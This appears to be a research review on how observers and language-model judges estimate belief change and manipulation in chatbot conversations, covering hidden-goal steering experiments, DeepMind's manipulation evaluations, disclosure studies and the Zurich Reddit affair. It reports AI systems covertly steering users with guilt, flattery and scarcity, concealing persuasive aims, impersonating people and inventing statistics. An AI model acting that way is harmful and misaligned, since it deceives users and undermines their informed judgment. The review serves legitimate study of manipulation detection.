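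The effect of similarity also seems to depend on group membership. When the researchers emphasised that participants were answering as university students, shared tastes made no difference to the gap between themselves and other students. For people outside the university, the gap was 1.43 when their tastes differed and 0.15 when they were similar. These results come from groups of 10 to 17 participants, so the exact sizes are not reliable. But they suggest that an observer who sees the participant as a member of the same group may pay less attention to how alike they are as individuals. In a political conversation, a remark that reveals the participant's party could affect the observer's estimate more than anything else she says.

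### Persuasion that people approve of

The self-other gap shrinks or reverses when people think it is good to be influenced. Duck and colleagues saw this for advertisements that students merely liked. For the least-liked advertisement in their first experiment, students rated the influence on themselves at 2.61 and on others at 3.90. For the most-liked one, they rated the influence on themselves at 6.13 and on others at 5.64. In the second experiment, however, students thought the advertisements they liked best affected themselves and others about equally.

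The students' rating of influence on others rose by 1.74 points between the least-liked and the most-liked advertisement. Their rating for themselves rose twice as much, which caused the reversal. Approval seems to make people expect more influence on both themselves and others, and they may be right, since an advertisement that people like may well work better.

Approval had a similar effect in *The (Un)desirable shield* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,373 Americans about warning labels on political disinformation made with AI. People who considered the labels desirable thought the labels had more influence, particularly when the disinformation targeted Republicans.

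The wording of the question also matters. Moser, Soucek and colleagues (2025), in *The first-person effect*, ran three studies with mock advertisements and distinguished between making people think and changing what they do. For socially desirable messages, such as those from non-profit organisations, participants said that the message made them reflect more than it would others. When asked about behaviour, they still thought that others would be more affected, apparently because doing what an advertisement says is less flattering than being thoughtful, even when the advertisement is for a good cause.

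A change of belief is somewhere between reflection and behaviour, so these results don't show which pattern it should follow. They suggest that researchers could create a gap by accident, for example by asking the participant whether a conversation "made you think" and the observer whether it "changed her mind".

#### Talking someone out of a false belief

Suppose a man who believes that the moon landings were staged rates his confidence at 80 before talking with a chatbot and 66 afterwards. If he now regards the chatbot's evidence as good, he has little reason to be embarrassed about listening to it. The research on desirability predicts that he will readily say that it influenced him, and that the gap between his estimate and an observer's will be small or even reversed. An observer who is glad that the man changed his mind may still expect a fairly large effect, as the students did for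 the advertisements they liked.

The man may still underreport his 14-point change, as participants did in Douglas and Sutton's study of the message against fossil fuels.

This research is also difficult to apply to transcripts because the usual survey asks one respondent to rate the influence on himself and on others, so his opinion of whether the message is desirable affects both ratings. With a transcript, the person being persuaded and the observer may disagree about whether the message is desirable. Suppose the chatbot had instead talked the man into believing that the landings were staged, raising his confidence from 52 to 66. He would again think he had been right to listen, but the observer would probably be appalled.

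People whom a chatbot has persuaded should have less motive to deny being influenced than people surveyed about advertisements. An observer's approval, however, depends on whether she agrees with the conclusion. Two observers on opposite sides of an issue could therefore give different estimates of how much the same conversation influenced the participant, even though the participant's own account and the measured change are the same.

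## Whether a transcript shows how far a belief moved

When two observers disagree about how far a belief moved, the transcript may not show whose estimate is closer. The woman in the opening case gave her ratings of 40 and 55 on a questionnaire, so neither number appears in the conversation. An observer has to infer the change from what the chatbot wrote and how she replied. If the transcript offers little evidence, the estimate will depend mostly on what the observer already believes about persuasion, and any bias in those beliefs will affect it more.

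Researchers have begun to test how much a transcript reveals, but nearly always with language models as the readers.

### An experiment with hidden incentives

The most direct test is *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose an everyday question to ask an AI assistant, such as whether to start investing. The researchers had paired each question with a statement of belief, which for the investing question was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Participants rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100, exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated the statement again.

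The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six versions of the assistant. Two gave balanced advice, and four secretly steered the participant towards a goal, which was harmful in two versions and beneficial in the other two. Before each reply, the steering versions received three tactics from a list of 17 that included guilt, flattery and scarcity, and could use one or none.

Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, counting moves in either direction. The changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points and a median near zero, so some participants moved a long way and many barely moved. The steering had some effect, since participants whose assistant had a harmful goal had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. But part of the movement was probably noise from answering the same question twice, which no reader could predict from the conversation.

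### Detecting manipulation and measuring change

Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score all 1,035 conversations using the instructions from four published frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. They then checked whether the scores rose with the size of the belief change. A correlation of 0 means that the scores don't tend to rise or fall with the size of the change, and 1 means that they track it perfectly.

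| What GPT-4o judged | Scale | Correlation with size of belief change |
|---|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness | 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
| Any unethical persuasion strategy | Yes or no | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness | 1 to 5 | 0.004 |
| Authenticity | 1 to 5 | −0.049 |
| Fairness | 1 to 5 | 0.018 |
| Lying, with a test called AI-LieDar | −1, 0 or +1 | 0.007 |
| Manipulation, with a test designed for courtrooms | Yes or no | 0.039 |
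| Manipulation, with a test based on film dialogue | Yes or no | −0.022 |

Only the rating of overall persuasiveness had a statistically significant correlation, at 0.137. The rating therefore accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in how the conversations ranked (0.137 squared is about 0.02). A correlation this weak can be significant because the sample was large. With 1,035 conversations, any correlation beyond about 0.06 passes the usual test.

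The detectors may still be good at detecting manipulation, because the methods a chatbot uses can vary independently of how far a belief moves. Shen and colleagues conclude that finding manipulative language and predicting belief change are different tasks. It may also matter that some of the tests came from settings very unlike a request for advice, and that a yes/no answer can't distinguish a conversation with one mild tactic from one full of them.

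Automated measures of persuasion also give inconsistent results. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published methods to rank the same fifteen language models by persuasiveness. Among the eight methods that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between two rankings was only 0.25, partly because some models refused the manipulative tasks. The rankings compare models, not individual conversations, but they are a reason not to treat any one persuasiveness score as a measure of what happened to a participant. Dementaviciute and colleagues also report that automated methods agree well with humans when scoring arguments, but that agreement is mixed when measuring changes in belief or behaviour.

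### Predicting the change directly

Shen and colleagues next gave four language models an observer's task. Each model read the belief statement, the participant's starting rating and the conversation, then predicted the final rating. The predicted change is the predicted final rating minus the starting rating.

| Model | Correlation with actual change | Average miss, in points | Root-mean-square miss, in points | Average error, in points |
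|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | 20.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | 21.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | 21.3 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |

The correlations are far higher than those of the manipulation detectors. Their squares imply that the predictions accounted for 15% to 21% of the variation in belief change, so models used to predict the change can get some of it right.

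The misses are still large, with a root-mean-square of about 20 points. This is the square root of the average squared miss, so it gives more weight to the worst predictions than the average miss does. The average miss is the average size of the misses, whether the predictions were too high or too low.

Someone who guessed, without reading a transcript, that nobody had moved would have been off by 15.7 points on average, because that was the average size of the actual changes. GPT-4o's average error was 1.4 points smaller than this, DeepSeek's and Gemini's were about the same, and Llama's was larger. The models had some success at identifying which participants had moved more, but their estimates of how far a particular person had moved were hardly better than assuming no change.

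The average error in the last column is the model's equivalent of observer error. DeepSeek's average was almost exactly zero because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but in a typical conversation its prediction was off by more than 15 points.

Participants could move in either direction, so it is doubtful that positive average errors mean a model predicted too much change and negative ones too little, as Shen and colleagues interpret them. Suppose an assistant with a beneficial goal lowers someone's agreement with the investing statement from 60 to 50, and a model predicts a final rating of 55. The model has underestimated the change by half, but its error is +5. Llama's average error of +2.8 shows that its predicted final agreement ratings were too high on average, but doesn't establish that it overestimated the assistants' influence.

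#### How much came from the conversation

The starting rating may also have helped the models. A participant who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95, and very high or low ratings tend to be less extreme when people answer again. A model could use this pattern to predict some of the change without using the conversation. Shen and colleagues take the correlations as evidence that the conversation carries a signal, but to know how strong that signal is, they would need to subtract what the starting rating alone can predict. An observer who has only the transcript would also lack the starting rating.

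Giving the models the participant's age, personality scores and other personal details made little consistent difference. It raised DeepSeek's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42 and slightly lowered GPT-4o's.

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that personal characteristics did help to predict change. 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with an AI system about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. A statistical model that used personal traits and measures of engagement accounted for 34% of the variation in how much participants said their opinion had changed. However, participants estimated this change themselves, so traits such as trust in AI may predict who admits to being influenced as well as who is influenced.

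In Carrillo and colleagues' study of Italian participants, people who enjoy hard thinking reported more change. The students whom Douglas, Sutton and Stathi asked about advertising assumed that such people are harder to influence. If the Italian participants' reports are roughly right, an observer who shares the students' assumption will underestimate how much a thoughtful participant changed.

#### Reading too much into a transcript

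When a transcript is only a weak signal of how far a belief moved, estimates based on it should stay closer to the average. Suppose a reader's impressions of conversations correlate at 0.46 with the actual change, as GPT-4o's predictions did, and one conversation seems one standard deviation more persuasive than average. The best estimate is that its participant moved about 10 points more than the average participant (0.46 times the standard deviation of the actual change, 22 points). A reader who assumes that the transcript shows exactly how far the belief moved would estimate 22 points more.

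This reader will overestimate the change in conversations that look very persuasive and underestimate it in conversations that look dull. These errors could average to zero, so a researcher who checked only the average would miss them. Even a reader who adjusts properly would have a root-mean-square error of about 20 points, because a correlation of 0.46 leaves most of the variation between participants unexplained.

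All the readers in this part of the study were language models. Their results indicate how much a reader can learn from the text, though a better reader might learn more. They don't show whether human readers would guess too high or too low.

### People whose views changed in online arguments

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested language models on arguments between people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The researchers paired 3,016 replies that had won a delta with 3,016 replies to the same posts that had not, and asked eight models whether each reply would change the poster's view.

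When the models played the role of the poster, they agreed only slightly with the real posters. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, compared with 54% to 59% for the models.

When the researchers then asked the models to judge as outside observers, all eight became less likely to predict that a reply would succeed. Gemini-2.5-Flash changed the most. It predicted success for about 80% of the replies as the poster and about 20% as an observer (estimated from its error rates), when the correct figure was 50% both times. The change of perspective reversed the direction of its bias but hardly affected its total error rate, which rose from 45.6% to 46.8%.

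Chen and colleagues note that this shift is the opposite of the third-person effect. They suggest that a model playing the poster accepts the argument it is given because models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. This tendency isn't evidence about human observers, so researchers can't use language models in their place to find out whether people's estimates are too high or too low.

The models also relied on somewhat different cues from those that predicted success with real posters. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to change a poster's view, but the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Replies that used only emotional appeals succeeded 42% of the time, while the models playing the poster predicted 24% on average. There were only about 60 such replies, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

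Deltas are an imperfect record of persuasion. A poster who partly accepts an argument may not award one, and people who invite strangers to change their minds are probably more open to persuasion than most. The forum test also covers only single replies, but a conversation with a chatbot includes the participant's reactions, which might help a reader judge how far the belief moved.

#### Simulated participants

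Language models can also overstate persuasion when they stand in for participants. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) had about 1,100 Americans either read a statement encouraging environmentally friendly behaviour or discuss the subject with a chatbot. They repeated the experiment with language models imitating these same people, and again with models playing invented characters.

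The real participants, the simulated imitations of them and the invented characters all rated their belief in climate change from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot or reading a written statement. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the imitations ended up 7.5 points higher than the real participants, and the invented characters 11.1 points higher. Across all three groups, the standard chatbot raised belief by 3.2 points more than the written statement did. Using simulations instead of people therefore changed final belief more than using the chatbot instead of the statement.

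Doudkin and colleagues found a large overestimate of persuasion. The observers in Chen and colleagues' experiment predicted too little persuasion, and the average errors in Shen and colleagues' study were small and mixed. Whether a language model overestimates or underestimates persuasion seems to depend on the task and the model's role in it.

### What researchers have asked human observers

There seems to be no published study in which people read conversations between an AI system and a human participant and estimated how far the participant's belief had moved, and researchers compared those estimates with the participant's ratings, though a wider search might find one. Existing studies with human readers each lack part of this design.

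In Dönmez and Falenska (2025), *I understand your perspective*, crowdworkers read a post from ChangeMyView with two replies and chose the reply "more likely to change the opinion holder's view". One reply was by a person who had won a delta, which posters award for changing their view, and the other was by GPT-3.5-turbo. The poster had never seen the AI's reply, so if a crowdworker preferred it, nobody could tell whether that was a mistake.

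The annotators in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) read whole transcripts of attempts to persuade a small language model. They answered whether the direction of its change in belief was reasonable and rated the amount from "very unreasonable" to "very reasonable". They were therefore judging how much the model should have moved given the arguments, whereas an observer of a human participant has to estimate how much she did move.

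Shen and colleagues also had two trained human annotators rate a small sample of their conversations for manipulation and for how strongly the assistant pursued a hidden goal. On a scale from 1 to 5, the steering assistants averaged 4.5 for pursuing a hidden goal and the balanced ones averaged 1.4. Their manipulation ratings differed almost as clearly. Human readers can therefore see much of what an assistant is doing, but the annotators did not estimate how far anyone's belief had moved.

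#### Google DeepMind's experiments on harmful manipulation

The largest relevant experiments with human participants come from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it using manipulative tactics, some talked with a model that had only the goal, and a control group read information cards.

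In the policy conversations, an automatic judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of responses from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% from the model given only a goal. Both models changed more minds than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two models. An observer who judged influence by counting tactics would probably have rated the first model as much more influential.

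The instructions to manipulate affected some measures in the investment and health conversations. Participants who already leaned towards the model's preferred investment strengthened that belief more often when the model had these instructions. In the health conversations, the instructions increased the share of people who changed sides. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether more frequent tactics caused these differences.

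Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged a group of people or made participants doubt their surroundings. The appeals to fear and guilt may have put people off, or the model may have used them after a participant resisted. Akbulut and colleagues did not adjust these correlations for the number of comparisons they made, so some may be due to chance.

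Whichever explanation is right, an observer who treats an appeal to fear as a sign of strong influence would tend to err on conversations like these. Crowdworkers and experts supplied 5,401 labels to help check the automatic judge, but they labeled which tactics appeared in a response, so the labels don't show whether human readers would have made that error.

### When participants and observers agree

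If observers can't see the change, checking whether they name the same influence as the participant may not be reliable either, because participants can be wrong about what influenced them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describes one of their experiments in which shoppers compared identical stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had influenced them.

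Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experimental situations to people who had not taken part, and asked them what would influence someone in that position. These observers named much the same causes as the participants did, and both groups were often wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants often infer what influenced them, rather than observing it. They rely on common ideas about what usually influences people, and outsiders have the same ideas.

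Suppose the woman says that a statistic about road accidents persuaded her, and the observer picks out the same statistic. They may agree only because both believe that statistics are persuasive. She could instead have been moved by the order of the arguments, or by how often the chatbot repeated that other cities had closed their centres. Their agreement would then make a wrong explanation look well supported.

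The same caution applies to estimates of how far a belief moved, although Nisbett and Wilson were mainly concerned with causes. The self-other gap is zero whenever both people make the same mistake. If the woman and the observer both say that she moved 5 points when she moved 15, both estimates are 10 points too low.

Observers and participants can hold the same ideas about what influences people and still give different answers. In Pronin's voting experiment, observers noticed the influence of party loyalty and the voters did not. Most people believe that parties sway voters, but each voter could find other reasons for her own choice. Observers and participants are more likely to make the same mistake when neither would think of the real cause, such as the position of a pair of stockings.

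### Whether visible tactics drive observers' estimates

A transcript lets an observer see flattery, warnings and repeated requests, but not how far the person's belief moved. An observer asked to estimate that change could easily rely on the tactics instead, and infer a large effect from heavy-handed ones. People seem to judge influence on others by how much persuasion those others are exposed to, as McLeod, Detenber and Eveland found for mass media.

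There is one hint in the language models' predictions that tactics drive estimates of belief change. Llama's errors were larger when the assistant had a harmful goal, and Shen and colleagues attribute this to Llama predicting too much change. The other three models' errors did not differ reliably between versions of the assistant. It is plausible that tactics drive human observers' estimates, but nobody appears to have tested this.

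Observers also see the participant's own messages, and may pay more attention to "I hadn't thought of that" than to anything the chatbot wrote. People tend to take such remarks at face value even when the speaker is under pressure. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* sorted 1,927 participant messages into 16 ways of responding to or resisting a manipulative assistant. A participant's objections might be better evidence of her belief than the assistant's tactics are, though she can also object throughout a conversation and change her mind afterwards.

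Obvious tactics might accompany small changes in belief because participants notice them. In the same experiment, which had 488 participants, those who saw labels identifying the assistant's tactics and hidden goal during the conversation moved 78% less towards that goal than those who saw no labels. Because the labels also revealed the goal, exposing the tactics may not alone account for the reduction. In a pilot study, participants had often recognised the manipulation on their own because the assistant was so blatant, and the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. A transcript that alarms an observer may likewise be one in which the participant recognised the manipulation.

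If observers do judge by visible tactics, they will overestimate the change in belief when a chatbot uses crude appeals to fear on someone who ignores them. They will underestimate it when a chatbot changes someone's mind with a calm series of factual claims, as the AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments often did.

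## How a judgment of influence becomes a verdict of manipulation

An observer can badly overestimate how far a participant moved and still judge correctly whether the chatbot manipulated her. The error distorts the verdict only if the observer treats a large influence as a sign of an illegitimate one. Someone reading the conversation about closing the city centre might do that by reasoning as follows:

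1. The conversation changed this woman's mind a good deal.
2. It would not have changed mine.
3. So something other than the arguments must have moved her.
4. So the chatbot manipulated her.

Few observers would spell this out, and some probably go directly from the size of the change to the verdict. The third-person effect concerns only the comparison between the woman and the observer. The observer infers the rest, and that inference can be wrong even when the comparison is right.

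### "It would not have changed my mind"

This claim depends on the observer's view of herself, and Douglas and Sutton found that people made larger errors about themselves than about others. The observer predicts her reaction rather than remembering it, but predictions seem no more reliable. Most people told Sommers and Bohns that they would refuse to hand over their phone, but hardly anyone who was actually asked refused.

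An observer can therefore become too suspicious, and reach too harsh a verdict, even if she is roughly right about the AI's effect on the woman. Suppose the observer correctly estimates that the woman moved 15 points, but believes she herself would have moved only 2 when she would have moved 12. She then sees a 13-point difference to explain, when the real difference is 3.

The claim can also be true without any manipulation. Suppose the chatbot accurately describes a study whose results are four times as likely if closing city centres reduces road injuries as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, anyone who hears this should multiply their odds by four. A participant who started at 50% should move to 80%, while an observer who started at 95% should move to just under 99%. The observer is right that the study would hardly have moved her, but the participant moved 30 points only because of the evidence.

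People also differ in what they care about. An argument about safe streets may matter a great deal to someone whose children cycle to school and very little to someone without children.

### What moved her, and whether it was legitimate

A large change in a participant's position calls for an explanation when the observer knows what she knew, starts from the same position and finds the arguments weak. But a weak argument in the transcript may not be what changed her mind. Carrillo and colleagues ran an automatic classifier over Italian participants' conversations with AI systems, and it flagged fallacies in about one turn in six, in both the participants' writing and the AI systems'. Yet participants' conviction in their starting positions stayed fairly stable over the four weeks. An observer who looks for bad reasoning will usually find some, whether or not it had any effect.

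Even if the arguments did persuade the participant, the chatbot may still have manipulated her. A team led by Hackenburg had earlier instructed GPT-4o to persuade people with facts and evidence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that 62% of its factual claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. A participant who responds sensibly to an argument that uses an invented statistic has still been misled by the chatbot.

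A participant may change her rating for reasons other than argument without having been manipulated. She may have trusted the source, as people reasonably do when they take a pharmacist's word about a medicine without hearing the evidence. She may also have been tired of the subject, or have read the question differently the second time.

An observer who holds the stereotype behind the third-person perception, that other people are weak-minded, can also attribute the change to the participant's gullibility and find no fault with the chatbot. She might instead accuse the chatbot of exploiting that gullibility, but then she needs some evidence of what it did. So it isn't obvious that a low opinion of the participant leads to more verdicts of manipulation.

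The question asked also affects how much the size of the change matters. An observer can answer "Did the chatbot try to manipulate her?" without knowing whether her rating changed. "Was she manipulated?" implies that the attempt worked, so an observer who imagines an effect where there was none will answer wrongly even after identifying the tactics correctly.

Large influence may not be useful evidence of manipulation, because there is only weak evidence that manipulative conversations move people much further than honest ones. In Google DeepMind's policy conversations, for instance, an AI instructed to manipulate used far more manipulative tactics but did not change significantly more minds.

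### Whether people condemn what they think is influential

No published study seems to have measured how much observers actually rely on apparent influence when judging manipulation in transcripts of AI conversations. The nearest evidence comes from research on the behavioural component of the third-person effect, most of it about censorship.

Xu and Gonzenbach's 2008 meta-analysis of this research, *Does a perceptual discrepancy lead to action?*, found that intentions to act on a message, for instance by censoring it, tend to rise with the self-other gap. The link is weak, with a correlation between r = .11 and r = .15, depending on the behaviour. Benjamin Lyons and Ye Sun give these figures in *Another Point of View*, their response to Perloff and Shen's 2023 review of the field's meta-analyses, *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It*. The gap accounts for roughly 1%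 to 2% of the variation in how much people want to act. The perception itself is far more robust, at r = .50.

If verdicts on transcripts followed the same pattern, an observer whose gap was one standard deviation above average would be only 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations more inclined to condemn. But these studies compare different people's opinions of the same kind of media, so they don't show how one observer would judge two conversations that seem to have had different effects.

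#### The gap or the influence on others

Researchers also disagree about whether people want to restrict a message because they think it affects others more than themselves, or simply because they think it affects others a lot.

In *On the behavioral component of the third-person effect* (2008), Sun, Shen and Pan defended the use of the gap between perceived influence on others and on oneself to predict behaviour. They argued that this gap makes people see a situation as a problem to put right, by restricting harmful messages, correcting ambiguous ones and amplifying good ones. In their online survey, the gap predicted such behaviour for all three kinds of message, even after they controlled for how much influence respondents perceived overall.

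In *Is the Third-Person Effect Real?* (2016), Chung and Moon challenged the use of the third-person gap, the difference between perceived influence on others and on oneself, to predict attitudes to censorship. They re-estimated the results of 13 earlier studies with 6,414 respondents and reanalysed data from another survey of 692. Perceived influence on others predicted these attitudes better than the gap did.

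Some algebra shows how both results can be true. Suppose that support for restriction depends on the two ratings separately:

support = p × (influence on others) + q × (influence on oneself)

The same equation, written in terms of the gap and the total, is

support = ½(p − q) × (others − oneself) + ½(p + q) × (others + oneself)

If p is 0.4 and q is 0, people pay no attention to how a message affects themselves, yet the gap still gets a weight of 0.2 with the total held constant. A researcher who looked only at that weight would conclude that the comparison between self and others matters, even though people never made it. The journal editor Schmierbach notes in *Another Point of View* that the two versions always fit the data equally well, because one is a rearrangement of the other.

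The comparison itself matters in this equation only if q is negative, so that among people who see the same influence on others, those who feel less affected themselves should support restriction more. The evidence for that is patchy. Guo and Johnson, in *Third-Person Effect and Hate Speech Censorship on Facebook*, found that students who saw more effect on themselves were more supportive of censoring hate speech, the opposite of what a negative q implies. Perceived influence on others might instead affect support for restriction only among people who feel immune. Baek and colleagues reported in 2019 that ratings of influence on self and on others interacted in predicting support for regulating fake news, but the surveys in *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* found no such interaction in nine tests.

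The two accounts differ on which mistakes distort an observer's verdict on a transcript. If people condemn a message because they think it influences others more than themselves, an observer who wrongly believes she is immune will judge too harshly. If they condemn it because of its perceived influence on others alone, only her errors about that influence matter, and the thought "it would not have changed my mind" plays little part. The censorship evidence favours the second, simpler account, in which people object to messages they think affect others strongly.

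#### Other reasons for condemning

Support for censorship is an imperfect measure of whether people think a message is manipulative. Someone may want to ban beer advertisements to protect teenagers without thinking the advertisements manipulate anyone.

People also condemn things for reasons unrelated to influence. *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* reports surveys of 544 American students and 727 other American adults about content involving sex, alcohol and violence. As in earlier research, people who thought the content harmed others supported censorship more. How much they thought it offended others predicted their support less well or not at all, but how much it offended them personally did predict it. Likewise, an observer who finds a chatbot's flattery repellent may call it manipulative regardless of how she thinks it affected the participant.

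Attitudes that have little to do with the particular message also matter. When McLeod and colleagues modelled support for censorship, paternalistic attitudes were the strongest predictor. Schmierbach suggests that people who generally think themselves better than average may both report larger gaps and want more control over what others see.

The verdict could even cause the estimate of influence, a possibility Lyons and Sun raise for the research on censorship. An observer reading a transcript might notice that the chatbot invented a source, decide that it behaved badly, and then assume that this must have worked. Her estimate of the influence would then agree with her verdict without having affected it.

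### What observers know and participants don't

Observers usually know more than participants about what the AI system was instructed to achieve. This knowledge could make their judgments harsher even if they did not tend to think others are easier to persuade than they are.

Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested the effect of such knowledge in a July 2026 experiment, which they reported that August in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. All participants were told that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

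The researchers randomly varied what else participants learned. A control group saw no notice. A second group saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it that both said their partner was an AI. A third group also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion without telling them, and the card quoted part of those instructions. The chatbot had no information about which group a participant was in.

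Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They also rated their agreement with "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me" from 1 to 7. The manipulation ratings in the table are the researchers' model estimates for a participant who began at the midpoint of the attitude scale.

| What participants learned | Participants | Average attitude change | Perceived manipulation |
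|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 509 | 12.6 points | 2.57 |
| The partner is an AI | 494 | 13.1 points | 2.62 |
| The partner is an AI with instructions to persuade | 497 | 6.3 points | 3.23 |

The label that only identified the AI had no important effect on attitudes or perceived manipulation. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 3.7 points on attitudes and 0.4 points on perceived manipulation. People learned little from the label, since 98% of the control group also said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports the same result on persuasion for written messages.

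Learning about the instructions cut the attitude change roughly in half. Warnings about AI can have a similar effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warnings reduced persuasion by 48% across its research team's combined experiments.

Participants who knew about the instructions also rated the conversation as more manipulative, even though it had influenced them less. If people judged manipulation by how far a conversation moved them, these participants should have given the lowest ratings. Their knowledge of the chatbot's purpose evidently outweighed any tendency to judge this way. These are group averages, however, so individuals may still have relied partly on how much they felt the conversation had changed their minds.

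#### Persuasion and manipulation

Even the informed participants leaned towards disagreeing that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, with an average of 3.23 on a scale whose midpoint is 4. Participants in the control group were already fairly aware that someone was trying to persuade them, averaging 4.63 out of 7 on questions about this, as one might expect after hearing that the conversation was campaign outreach. People can evidently recognise an attempt at persuasion without calling it manipulation. Participants who think they are getting neutral advice would probably learn more from such a disclosure, and might react more strongly.

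The disclosure revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these three things people objected to. That matters for judging whether informed observers are too harsh. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, citing the philosopher Robert Noggle among others, hold that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed. By that standard, an observer who has read the instructions has seen the best available evidence of manipulation, and a participant who gives a milder verdict may lack that evidence.

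Participants' earlier opinions also mattered. The researchers' model implies that someone who began fully opposed to the policy would rate the conversation 0.94 points more manipulative than someone who began fully in favour. That is more than the 0.66 points the disclosure added compared with the control group. Opponents may have been quicker to resent the same arguments, or the chatbot may have pressed them harder. If observers react the same way, those who dislike a chatbot's conclusion will call the chatbot manipulative more often than those who share its conclusion.

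These ratings all came from participants, so they are only indirect evidence about observers. If observers responded to the instructions as participants did, an informed observer and an uninformed participant would differ by about two-thirds of a point on this scale even if there were no third-person effect. The true figure for observers could be larger or smaller, because learning about the instructions also changed how participants behaved in the conversation, and an observer who learns about them afterwards can't affect it. About 15% of the informed participants openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7% of the control group.

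### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

In a 2025 dispute on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, outsiders condemned AI-written comments that participants had approved of. Researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 of these comments over about four months, using accounts that appeared to belong to people. Users awarded the accounts over 100 deltas for changing their views. The researchers told the moderators only after they had finished collecting data, and in April the moderators told the forum about the study and called it psychological manipulation.

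One account posed as a male victim of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, an AI model first inferred the original poster's age, gender, politics and other personal details from their earlier posts. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments.

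The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that asking for consent would have made the experiment impossible. The moderators complained to the university, which issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

The moderators mainly objected that nobody had consented to take part, that the accounts had lied about who was writing, that the researchers had profiled users, and that the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. These objections would stand even if the comments had earned no deltas. The moderators also didn't estimate how far anyone's view had moved, so observer error can't be calculated. The case resembles the third-person effect in that people whose views had changed thought the arguments were good, while people whose views had not changed thought the posters had been manipulated.

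Profiling also seems to have added little to the persuasion, even though it was among the practices that people found most disturbing. According to the draft, comments that drew on a poster's personal details earned deltas 18% of the time, compared with 17% for AI comments without that information.

The posters and the moderators also had different information. A poster who awarded a delta to a trauma counsellor believed the reply drew on years of work with patients, while the moderators knew there was no counsellor. It therefore doesn't follow from the posters' approval that the influence was fair, or from the moderators' disapproval that outsiders overrate influence.

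Announcing the draft's success rates may have made some readers angrier, and the third-person effect could have contributed. But a delta records only that a poster credited a reply with changing their view. Posters didn't rate their views before and after, so the size of any change is unknown. Nobody systematically asked them, after they learned who had written the comments, whether they still thought they had changed their minds for good reasons.

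## What the bias would do to measured manipulation rates, and how to test for it

Companies and regulators usually care more about how often an AI system manipulates people than about a single verdict. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing, and that developers now test for it before releasing a model. If the measured manipulation rate comes from observers' verdicts, a shared tendency to overrate or underrate influence will change it.

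### How a bias changes the count

Suppose observers read 1,000 conversations, of which 200 are manipulative by a standard that everyone accepts. For each type of conversation, observers' impressions of how manipulative it was follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for legitimate conversations and 1.5 for manipulative ones. Observers flag every conversation with an impression above 1.0.

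The two bell curves overlap, so observers make mistakes even without a bias. They flag 69.1% of the manipulative conversations (the hit rate) and 15.9% of the legitimate ones (the false-alarm rate). The measured manipulation rate is therefore 26.5%, although the true rate is 20%. The table shows what happens when a bias raises or lowers every impression by 0.5.

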